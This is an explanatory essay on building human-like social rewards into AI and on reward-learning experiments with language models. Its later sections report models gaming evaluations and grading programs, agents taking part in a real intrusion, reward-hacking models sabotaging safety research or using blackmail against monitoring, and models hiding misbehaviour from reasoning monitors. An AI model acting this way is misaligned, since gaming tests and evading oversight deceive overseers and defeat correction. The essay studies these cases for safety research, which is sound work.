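Suppose Tom's pain counts as −3. With a friendliness of 1 and an importance of 1, Nadia's reward is −3. If Tom were her boss, with an importance of 2, her reward would be −6. If he were an enemy, with a friendliness of −1 and an importance of 1, it would be +3.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

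| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their distress feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you and bad when they are displeased |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their distress feels good and their happiness feels bad | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

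Approval Reward doesn't require a circuit of its own. Eye contact is one of the strongest triggers of the circuit that produces it, and someone who makes eye contact with a person is usually thinking about that person. People therefore learn to want others to feel good about them in particular.

Imagining approval brings a weaker version of the same reward. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing. If Nadia's friends admire honesty, she can feel proud of telling the truth even when none of them is there. He thinks this is how a wish for approval develops into pride and a habit of following norms. It also leads to flattery and to blaming others for mistakes.

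Byrnes wants to give a machine both friendly rewards because Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous. A powerful machine that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward would give it a reason to care that people object.

Byrnes would probably leave out the rewards that concern enemies by fixing the friendliness setting at a positive value. He argues that a machine wouldn't need spite to stop a bully, because it could plan how to protect the victim out of sympathy. But a machine that reads people's feelings by comparing them with its own may misunderstand spite if it has never felt any, so he thinks it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

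Leaving out enmity may also make the machine less likely to enforce norms. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that a wish for approval can't explain how people first came to punish rule-breakers, since punishing them brings no approval until others admire it. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and that others then learn to read anger at a rule-breaker as support for the rule. In this account, the anger comes from the part of the circuit that he would remove.

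### What neuroscientists have found

Neuroscientists have identified cells that make rodents want company. In 2016, Gillian Matthews, Kay Tye and colleagues reported that a day of isolation strengthened the connections onto certain dopamine neurons in the brainstems of mice. When the researchers activated these neurons, the mice became more interested in other mice. The mice also avoided the place where the neurons had been activated, which suggests that the activation felt unpleasant.

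In 2025, Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found two groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that are involved in the need for company and work somewhat like those for hunger and fullness. One group becomes active when a mouse is alone and the other when it rejoins its companions. Company satisfied the need only if it included touch.

These results are good evidence that inborn circuits can create a social motive, but wanting company is different from caring how one's companions feel. A jailer, for example, could satisfy a need for company by spending time with a prisoner. Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit and sees little use for that circuit in making a machine safe.

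Experiments on helping behavior come closer to showing sympathy. Byrnes cites one in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and another in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. But he says a simpler reward could explain both results. For instance, rats might make a certain squeak when happy, and other rats might find that squeak rewarding.

Ordinary learning can also create concern for someone. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, describes a study in which people came to care more about a person whose joy had coincided with their own rewards, and kept caring after the rewards stopped. If such concern lasts long enough, it is a problem for Byrnes's argument that people soon unlearn a desire that no longer predicts any reward. He could reply that the pairing changed how friendly or important the person seemed,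 and that Sympathy Reward then kept the concern going.

Byrnes is confident about the general learning mechanisms but calls his account of specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the neurons for friend and enemy are, but says they are probably among hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied yet.

### Caring about the wrong things

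In his 2026 notes, Byrnes discusses three ways things could go wrong even if engineers managed to build Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into a powerful machine. He writes part of the discussion as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, who both express his own views.

The machine might care about the wrong beings. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human sympathy depends on rough detectors for things like faces and voices, and learning extends it to some animals but not others.

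Byrnes thinks engineers could build similar detectors with existing methods and tune them to people. The machine would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to. The detectors would help the machine recognise people but wouldn't ensure that it kept paying attention to them. Another person's distress brings a negative reward, which a learner can avoid by helping, by looking away or by coming to see the sufferer as less than a person.

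People seem to look away from suffering when they expect empathy to be exhausting. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* reports that participants with this expectation dehumanised a member of a stigmatised group, but not when the researchers suggested that empathy would be inspiring and rewarding. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is part of the reason people don't always look away, because others admire compassion. For this to work in a machine, the machine would need to admire people who expect it not to look away.

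### Good conduct that nobody can check

A machine might also behave well only while someone could catch it. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of reward by lying and loses 100 if it is caught. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is 5, so the agent tells the truth. If it becomes clever enough to cut that chance to one in a million, the expected loss falls to 0.0001 and it lies. If it also loses 5 units in pride whenever it lies, it tells the truth in both cases.

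Byrnes's pessimist doubts that pride can last without real approval and disapproval, since people may behave badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash into admiring them. Byrnes himself worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he publicly disagrees with people he knows will think less of him for it. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and is not just afraid of being caught.

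This is one person's introspection, and another's experience suggests that what people feel proud of can change. A reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), also by Byrnes, described replacing the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional one of his own choosing. He then began to feel proud of acting in his own interest, which he had almost never done before. A machine that could choose its imagined audience might also change what it feels proud of.

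Byrnes himself thinks some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the machine develops them in the right way. He worries about a machine that is meant to learn honesty by seeking one person's approval. The machine is rewarded whenever that person approves, even if it hasn't been honest, so it will probably learn to seem honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than honesty.

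Byrnes would rather give the machine an innate dislike of confusion and an innate pleasure in understanding. It might then come to admire people who find out the truth and share it, and take pride in doing so itself. He thinks something like this happened to him. He admits the plan is convoluted and expects it to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less.

Engineers would also face a difficult choice about when to stop training the machine's emotional reactions. If they keep training them on examples of happy people, the machine may eventually respond just as favourably to people it has drugged. If they stop, the machine will go on learning about the world, and its old reactions may no longer apply to the same things. Byrnes leans towards continuing the training, though he dislikes both options.

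### Goals that crowd out virtues

Even if pride in honesty lasts, a desire for a particular outcome might gradually override it. A machine that wanted everyone to feel bliss, and also wanted to respect social norms, could slowly change the norms, without having to break any, until people accepted being put on heroin drips.

The optimist replies that a machine with good foresight would notice this pattern, and that the part of it that cared about norms would object. He also argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without taking over. Byrnes accepts that this argument isn't conclusive. Sympathy could jump suddenly from having no effect to overwhelming the other motives, or the right strength for a weak machine could be wrong for a powerful one. He concludes that the problem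 can be solved in principle but that nobody knows the right balance.

### Psychopaths, outsiders and rulers

Differences between people give some evidence about how reliably human rewards lead to kindness. Studies using the standard clinical assessment usually find psychopathy in around 1% of adults, while studies using broader questionnaires find more. Byrnes, who uses the word "sociopath", guesses that about 99% of people have an inner motive to follow and enforce norms.

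His preferred explanation for the exceptions is low physiological arousal, which would reduce the importance of other people in the formula above. If Tom's importance fell to 0.05, his pain would give Nadia a reward of only −0.15, while her hunger would be just as strong. If this is right, engineers might produce sympathy by adjusting a few settings, but a small error could produce a capable machine with almost no sympathy.

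A society can cope with one ruthless official in a hundred because the other 99 have a chance of catching that official. A million copies of one machine would not provide this protection because they would share the same motives, so if one were ruthless, the others would be too.

Most cruelty to outsiders doesn't require psychopathy. People who loved their families have owned slaves and taken part in massacres. Approval Reward can make this worse, because someone whose friends admire ruthlessness may take pride in being ruthless. By the logic of the existence proof, the human reward function also shows that a reward function can lead to slavery.

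Rulers with unchecked power are the closest human comparison to a machine that nobody can control. Byrnes suggests that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers partly because approval feels good, and that honest subordinates also start to flatter them. The flattery would remove much of the disapproval that might have restrained them. His optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, as a ruler who stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee's government detained opponents without trial, and his power was never absolute.

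History can't show how an average person would behave with such power, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek and win it. Parents are a more encouraging example, since they have almost complete power over a baby who can't report them, and most take good care of it. But their care may depend on drives specific to parenthood, which Byrnes doesn't propose to copy.

### Values from culture and imitation

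Many psychologists think people inherit mechanisms specifically for norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes mechanisms that let people detect and follow the rules around them and punish those who break them. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that an account based on cultural evolution fits the evidence better. Theories also differ about how much general learning can explain. Westra and Andrews's *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* lists reinforcement learning among the proposed explanations.

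Byrnes's theory leaves the content of norms to culture, since the same wish for approval could make one group proud of honesty and another proud of ruthlessness. If culture is the main influence on human social motives, copying the brain's rewards without a human upbringing might achieve little. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also combines reward with culture, arguing that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. This still requires people to find approval rewarding, because someone who understands a culture's norms, such as a con artist, may not want to follow them.

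Developers would therefore have to choose the people around the machine as well as its rewards. Byrnes suggests they could decide whose approval the machine wants by using software that recognises people in video. This would give them more control than parents have over whom a teenager admires, and a great deal of influence over the machine's values.

Language models may have acquired human norms without any of this. Byrnes agrees that imitating people has given them some of the behaviour he attributes to Approval Reward. Many people take this as a sign that safe AI is achievable, while pessimists argue that the good behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI.

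One reader of *6 reasons* objected that developers are already building sophisticated systems that don't pursue goals ruthlessly, and that this will probably continue. Byrnes answered that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. He pointed out that the only known methods for building a superhuman Go player make it pursue only winning.

Language models now learn from rewards as well as by imitation, so neither side can base its argument on imitation alone. Norms that a model learned from human writing may survive if later rewards are consistent with them. If breaking the norms earns more reward, training may gradually remove them.

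### Evidence that would decide

Byrnes suggests looking for his circuit by tracing where the signals from an inborn face detector go. Researchers could then silence each group of neurons the signals reach. If silencing one group stopped rats from helping a friend but didn't affect their appetite or their wish for company, his theory would look much more plausible. If no such group existed, or if rats simply found another rat's happy squeak rewarding, engineers would have less to copy.

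Byrnes thinks the circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval, so damage to it should also weaken both. Personality surveys are a poor test of whether the two share a circuit. If surveys showed the two traits varying separately, he could say that different situations trigger the circuit in different people, which is how he already explains why some people have much more of one trait than the other.

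An experiment with simulated agents could separate the effects of rewards from those of culture. Researchers would give social rewards to some agents and not to others, then raise half of each group in an honest community and half in a dishonest one. If the community determined how honest an agent became, whatever its rewards, that would strengthen the case for culture. If only agents with social rewards adopted their community's norms, that would support Byrnes's account.

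The researchers could then give the agents more power and make their lies harder to detect. If an agent stayed honest, that would support Byrnes's optimist, unless the agent had recognised the test and was behaving well for that reason. To rule this out, they would have to examine the agent's internal activity for signs that it expected to be watched.

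## What reward experiments on artificial agents show

Language models are the most capable artificial systems that learn from rewards, but they first learn from an enormous amount of text. Lessons about rewards from brains and evolution apply to these models only to the extent that rewards shape what they can do and what they try to do.

### How much language models owe to reward

In July 2026, Byrnes argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that large language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. He counts both the long first stage of training on internet text and later training on worked examples as imitation. The rewards he contrasts with this are mainly scores from automatic checks, such as tests on code. He thinks training on these scores makes the models much more useful but contributes far less to their abilities than imitation does.

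One of his reasons is that reward training gives a model less to learn from than text prediction does. A model that learns to predict text gets a correction for every word. A model that learns from reward may write hundreds of thousands of words and then receive only a signal of whether it succeeded. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reward training offers about a millionth as much information for the same amount of computation. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements.

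Byrnes also notes that the reasoning models write before they answer is still mostly recognisable language, even though rewards generally depend only on the answer and so do nothing to keep the reasoning readable. He takes this as a sign that rewards have not changed the models very much. One reader objected that scientists can write in ordinary language while the thinking behind it changes a lot. Byrnes replied that readable reasoning is compatible with some new ways of thinking, but not with a complete transformation.

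Researchers can test the claim more directly by giving a model many tries at each problem. If the model sometimes solved a problem before reward training, the training only made it succeed more often. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reward training raised the first-try success rate of the model Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The model had become more reliable but less varied. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that rewards also made facts easier to recall, but the advantage shrank as the number of tries approached 256, so the models had apparently learned most of these facts before reward training.

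The best evidence against Byrnes comes from models that search for information or write formal code. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used questions that require two searches. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first find out who the director is. One copy of a small model learned from rewards for correct answers, and another imitated expert solutions to the same 200 training questions. With 64 tries at each of 100 new two-step questions, the original model solved 77, the imitating copy 73 and the rewarded copy 81. The rewarded copy solved nine questions that the imitating copy did not, and the reverse happened once.

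This is a difference of a few questions, and a model that fails 64 times might succeed on the next try. Zhai and colleagues also found that rewards mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had. The gap is larger in *AuXSpec* (2026), where models write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With up to 256 tries at each of 300 problems, a model trained with rewards solved 33 that a model trained only by imitation did not, and missed one that the imitation-trained model solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after reward training than the original model did with sixteen.

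Byrnes responds to results like these by arguing that a model can solve new problems by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is one in 100 billion billion, so it will almost certainly fail in any practical number of tries. If training with rewards raises its success at each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem about 36% of the time without having learned any new step. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a new ability.

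Agents may also learn more from more detailed rewards than these comparisons suggest. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced a desired behaviour in about 0.5% of its attempts. Rewarding complete success did not help, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. This fits Marblestone's view that detailed training signals speed up learning. However, whoever writes such a reward has to know what partial progress looks like.

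Companies use a lot of computing power for this stage of training. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more computing power to train its coding model after the first stage than during it. Cursor later said that 85% of the computing power for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning combined. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that for 18 months OpenAI improved its models only by further training a single base model, GPT-4o. Even if these claims are right, they describe recent improvements, while Byrnes is asking where all of a model's abilities come from.

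*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) proposes an explanation for why rewards can have such a large effect while carrying so little information. Most of what a model learns by predicting text is unrelated to any particular task, whereas a reward concerns only success at that task. Rewards can therefore produce a large improvement in as few as ten training steps. But they work only if earlier training has brought the model close to the right behaviour, and they could not teach it language from scratch.

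One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that a change in a model's goals might take little information but matters enormously, while knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for has no bearing on safety. Byrnes largely agreed, but added that models also learn something like goals from text. For example, a model trained on many stories predicts that a person who feels cold will put on a coat, and it may act on that prediction once it can use tools. He thinks rewards gradually weaken the decency that models get from imitation, though he doesn't know how fast.

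### Passing the test without doing the task

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Current models can cheat in more varied ways, and this has made it hard even to measure what they can do.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of one hour means that a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy. For instance, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software.

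Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. The same choice made an enormous difference to METR's estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
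| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The test doesn't show where GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat, although we would expect a habit of exploiting tests if cheating had sometimes earned rewards in training.

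Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe a more serious incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the program that graded them. It also found that some agents refused to take part or held back. Brennan and colleagues caution that none of this shows how the agents acquired their behaviour.

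Learning to cheat may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a result from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), in which models that learned to exploit coding tests went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions presented this cheating as acceptable, models still cheated but did not show the wider misbehaviour.

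Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to pass them. Models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end of training. The researchers then tested them in other situations, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than before, but models that had been told cheating was acceptable behaved about as well as those that had never learned it.

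The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the model took cheating to mean. Jose and Stastny tried to teach it a harmless meaning beforehand by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploiting tests as a way to help developers find faults. The model endorsed this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without this training.

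Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create new associations but don't easily override existing ones. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat took on those views. Rats' readiness to associate sickness with food is a rough parallel, but a language model gets its dispositions from text, where people who cheat often do other bad things as well.

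Other experiments have had weaker results. Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit from presenting cheating as acceptable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found some misaligned behaviour in reward-hacking models, including more sabotage of oversight, but the models scored 0% on its main measure of misalignment. Cheating can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour, but these experiments don't show how often it does in ordinary training.

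### Separate drives in one agent

An agent with several needs usually gets a single reward. The homeostatic formula, for example, combines hunger and thirst into one number. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) instead gave each need its own learner within the agent.

Suppose the food learner values going left at 5 and right at 1, while the water learner values left at 0 and right at 3. If the agent adds these values, it goes left, because left totals 5 and right totals 4. The water learner then learns what is on the left, although it would have gone right by itself. The agent therefore explores without a reward for curiosity. In simulations, agents with separate learners also brought their needs under control sooner than agents with one summed reward, and coped better when conditions changed.

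These simulated creatures only had to keep a few internal quantities near their set points. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) credits the idea of separate learners to Dulberg and colleagues, but its own agent had a single controller and still learned where to find the two resources it needed. Separate learners may help more in a complicated world, but they would not solve the problem Byrnes called a snake pit, in which every available signal rewards something dangerous.

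### Letting a machine search for the reward

Developers can also automate the outer loop. In 2023, a system called Eureka used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots and revise them according to how well the robots learned. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that an automated search had found a new learning rule by testing it on many agents. People still supplied the objective for both searches. Eureka used a score for each robot task, and Oh and colleagues used the rewards in the agents' training environments.

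*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example of a wrong objective making an agent worse. A program repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an AI agent and kept the changes that an automated judge scored highly. The agent was supposed to notice missing tax clauses, but an incorrect label made one of its correct warnings look like a false alarm. The program therefore deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at noticing missing clauses.

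This search changed instructions rather than rewards, but a search for rewards could fail in the same way. A single wrong score from the judge would have done little harm by itself, but the search used it repeatedly. Natural selection is not vulnerable to this error because it does not rely on anyone's scores.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more deliberate method that uses people's foresight:

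1. List what the system should do and keep asking why each item matters. Someone who wants a car to avoid traffic, for example, may really want a shorter journey.
2. Choose measurable outcomes for these deeper objectives, and leave out any that others already account for.
3. Ask people to choose between possible results until their answers determine how much each outcome should count.

Suppose the outcomes are minutes of travel and sudden jolts, and a passenger would accept 10 extra minutes to avoid one jolt, but not 30. The penalty for a jolt should then be between 10 and 30 times the penalty for a minute. Asking whether the passenger would accept 20 minutes halves that range, and a few more questions narrow it further.

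This could prevent many careless mistakes, but the method assumes that people can find measurable outcomes for whatever they care about. Shi and Knox suggest measuring passenger discomfort by asking passengers how satisfied they are, but a capable agent might learn to manipulate their answers. When an agent could game an outcome, they recommend using several outcomes at once, so that the agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what people want. Taste and the gut together similarly help protect mice from being fooled by sweetener.

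### Selection among AI systems

Developers copy some AI systems and discard others, so selection can also act on AI even when no one has designed a search. Brennan and colleagues model copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only copies that choose the task reproduce, and in the rest, only copies that follow the rule reproduce.

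Suppose there are 1,000 copies at the start and each successful copy produces two. Four generations reward the task, and then one rewards conduct.

| Share choosing the task | Copies after four generations | Copies after the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 6,554 | 2,621 |
| 90% | 10,498 | 2,100 |
| 100% | 16,000 | 0 |

Always choosing the task gives each copy its best chance of success, but if every copy does this, the whole population dies out the first time conduct matters. Brennan and colleagues prove that the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of the copies choose the task, matching how often the environment rewards it. This is because copies that make the same choice succeed or fail together. If each copy instead had an independent 80% chance of being rewarded for the task, the population would grow fastest if they all chose it every time.

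Giving an agent fixed weights for the task and the rule creates a different problem, because a large enough stake in the task outweighs the rule. Suppose the rule counts for 5, the task counts for whatever is at stake, and a standard logistic function turns the difference into the probability that the agent breaks the rule. With 1 at stake, the agent breaks the rule about 2% of the time. With 10 at stake, it does so 99% of the time, even if people never approve. The weights that Shi and Knox fit to people's preferences could have this weakness, since they also let a large enough gain on one outcome make up for a loss on another.

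Brennan and colleagues therefore consider an agent that learns from experience how often people reward each choice. For example, it could start with one imaginary reward for each choice and then see people reward good conduct 98 times. It would then choose the task 1% of the time. If developers moved it to a test environment that rewarded only the task, it would choose the task about a third of the time after 49 rewards and half the time after 98. Longer experience with people makes good conduct harder to undo, though an agent that forgets old experience is easier to change.

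*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when selection would favour AI systems that help people at some disadvantage to themselves. In the model, copies of a system share hardware and software, so they sometimes fail together. People then restore some systems and may prefer those that have been helpful.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that helpful systems multiply by 1.8 in a normal generation and selfish ones by 2, and that every tenth generation brings a failure. If people restore half of the helpful systems but only 5% of the selfish ones, each helpful system leaves about 99 copies after ten generations and each selfish one about 26. If both kinds can restore half of their copies without people, each selfish system leaves 256 copies and each helpful one still leaves about 99. Helpfulness therefore survives only as long as AI systems depend on people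 and people can tell which systems are helpful.

Lo and Zhao find that if people judge AI systems imperfectly, strong penalties for selfish behaviour can favour systems that only appear helpful or that evade control.

Both papers describe what selection would do under simplified rules. Real developers don't copy systems in fixed proportion to their success, and they can examine a system before deciding whether to release it. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but they say these don't show that the same processes govern the language models people use.

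### What evolution could not do

A model that exploits a test resembles a rat drinking saccharin, but it is more like a person who purifies a drug, because the rat was given the saccharin and did not have to find a loophole. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how its evaluation worked, so it could look for weaknesses that nobody had shown it.

Developers have options that evolution never had. Jose and Stastny repaired the faults in their coding problems and trained the same original model again without teaching it to cheat. They could repeat each version of the experiment several times and change only one thing between versions. Developers can also tell a model what a reward is for, which evolution had no way to do. In some of these models, a sentence or two in the instructions was enough to keep cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour.

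Developers can also read a model's reasoning, although using it in training can backfire. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models on whether their reasoning looks good. It is also somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, because outsiders who test a model only before release could not tell whether it had improved or learned to avoid detection.
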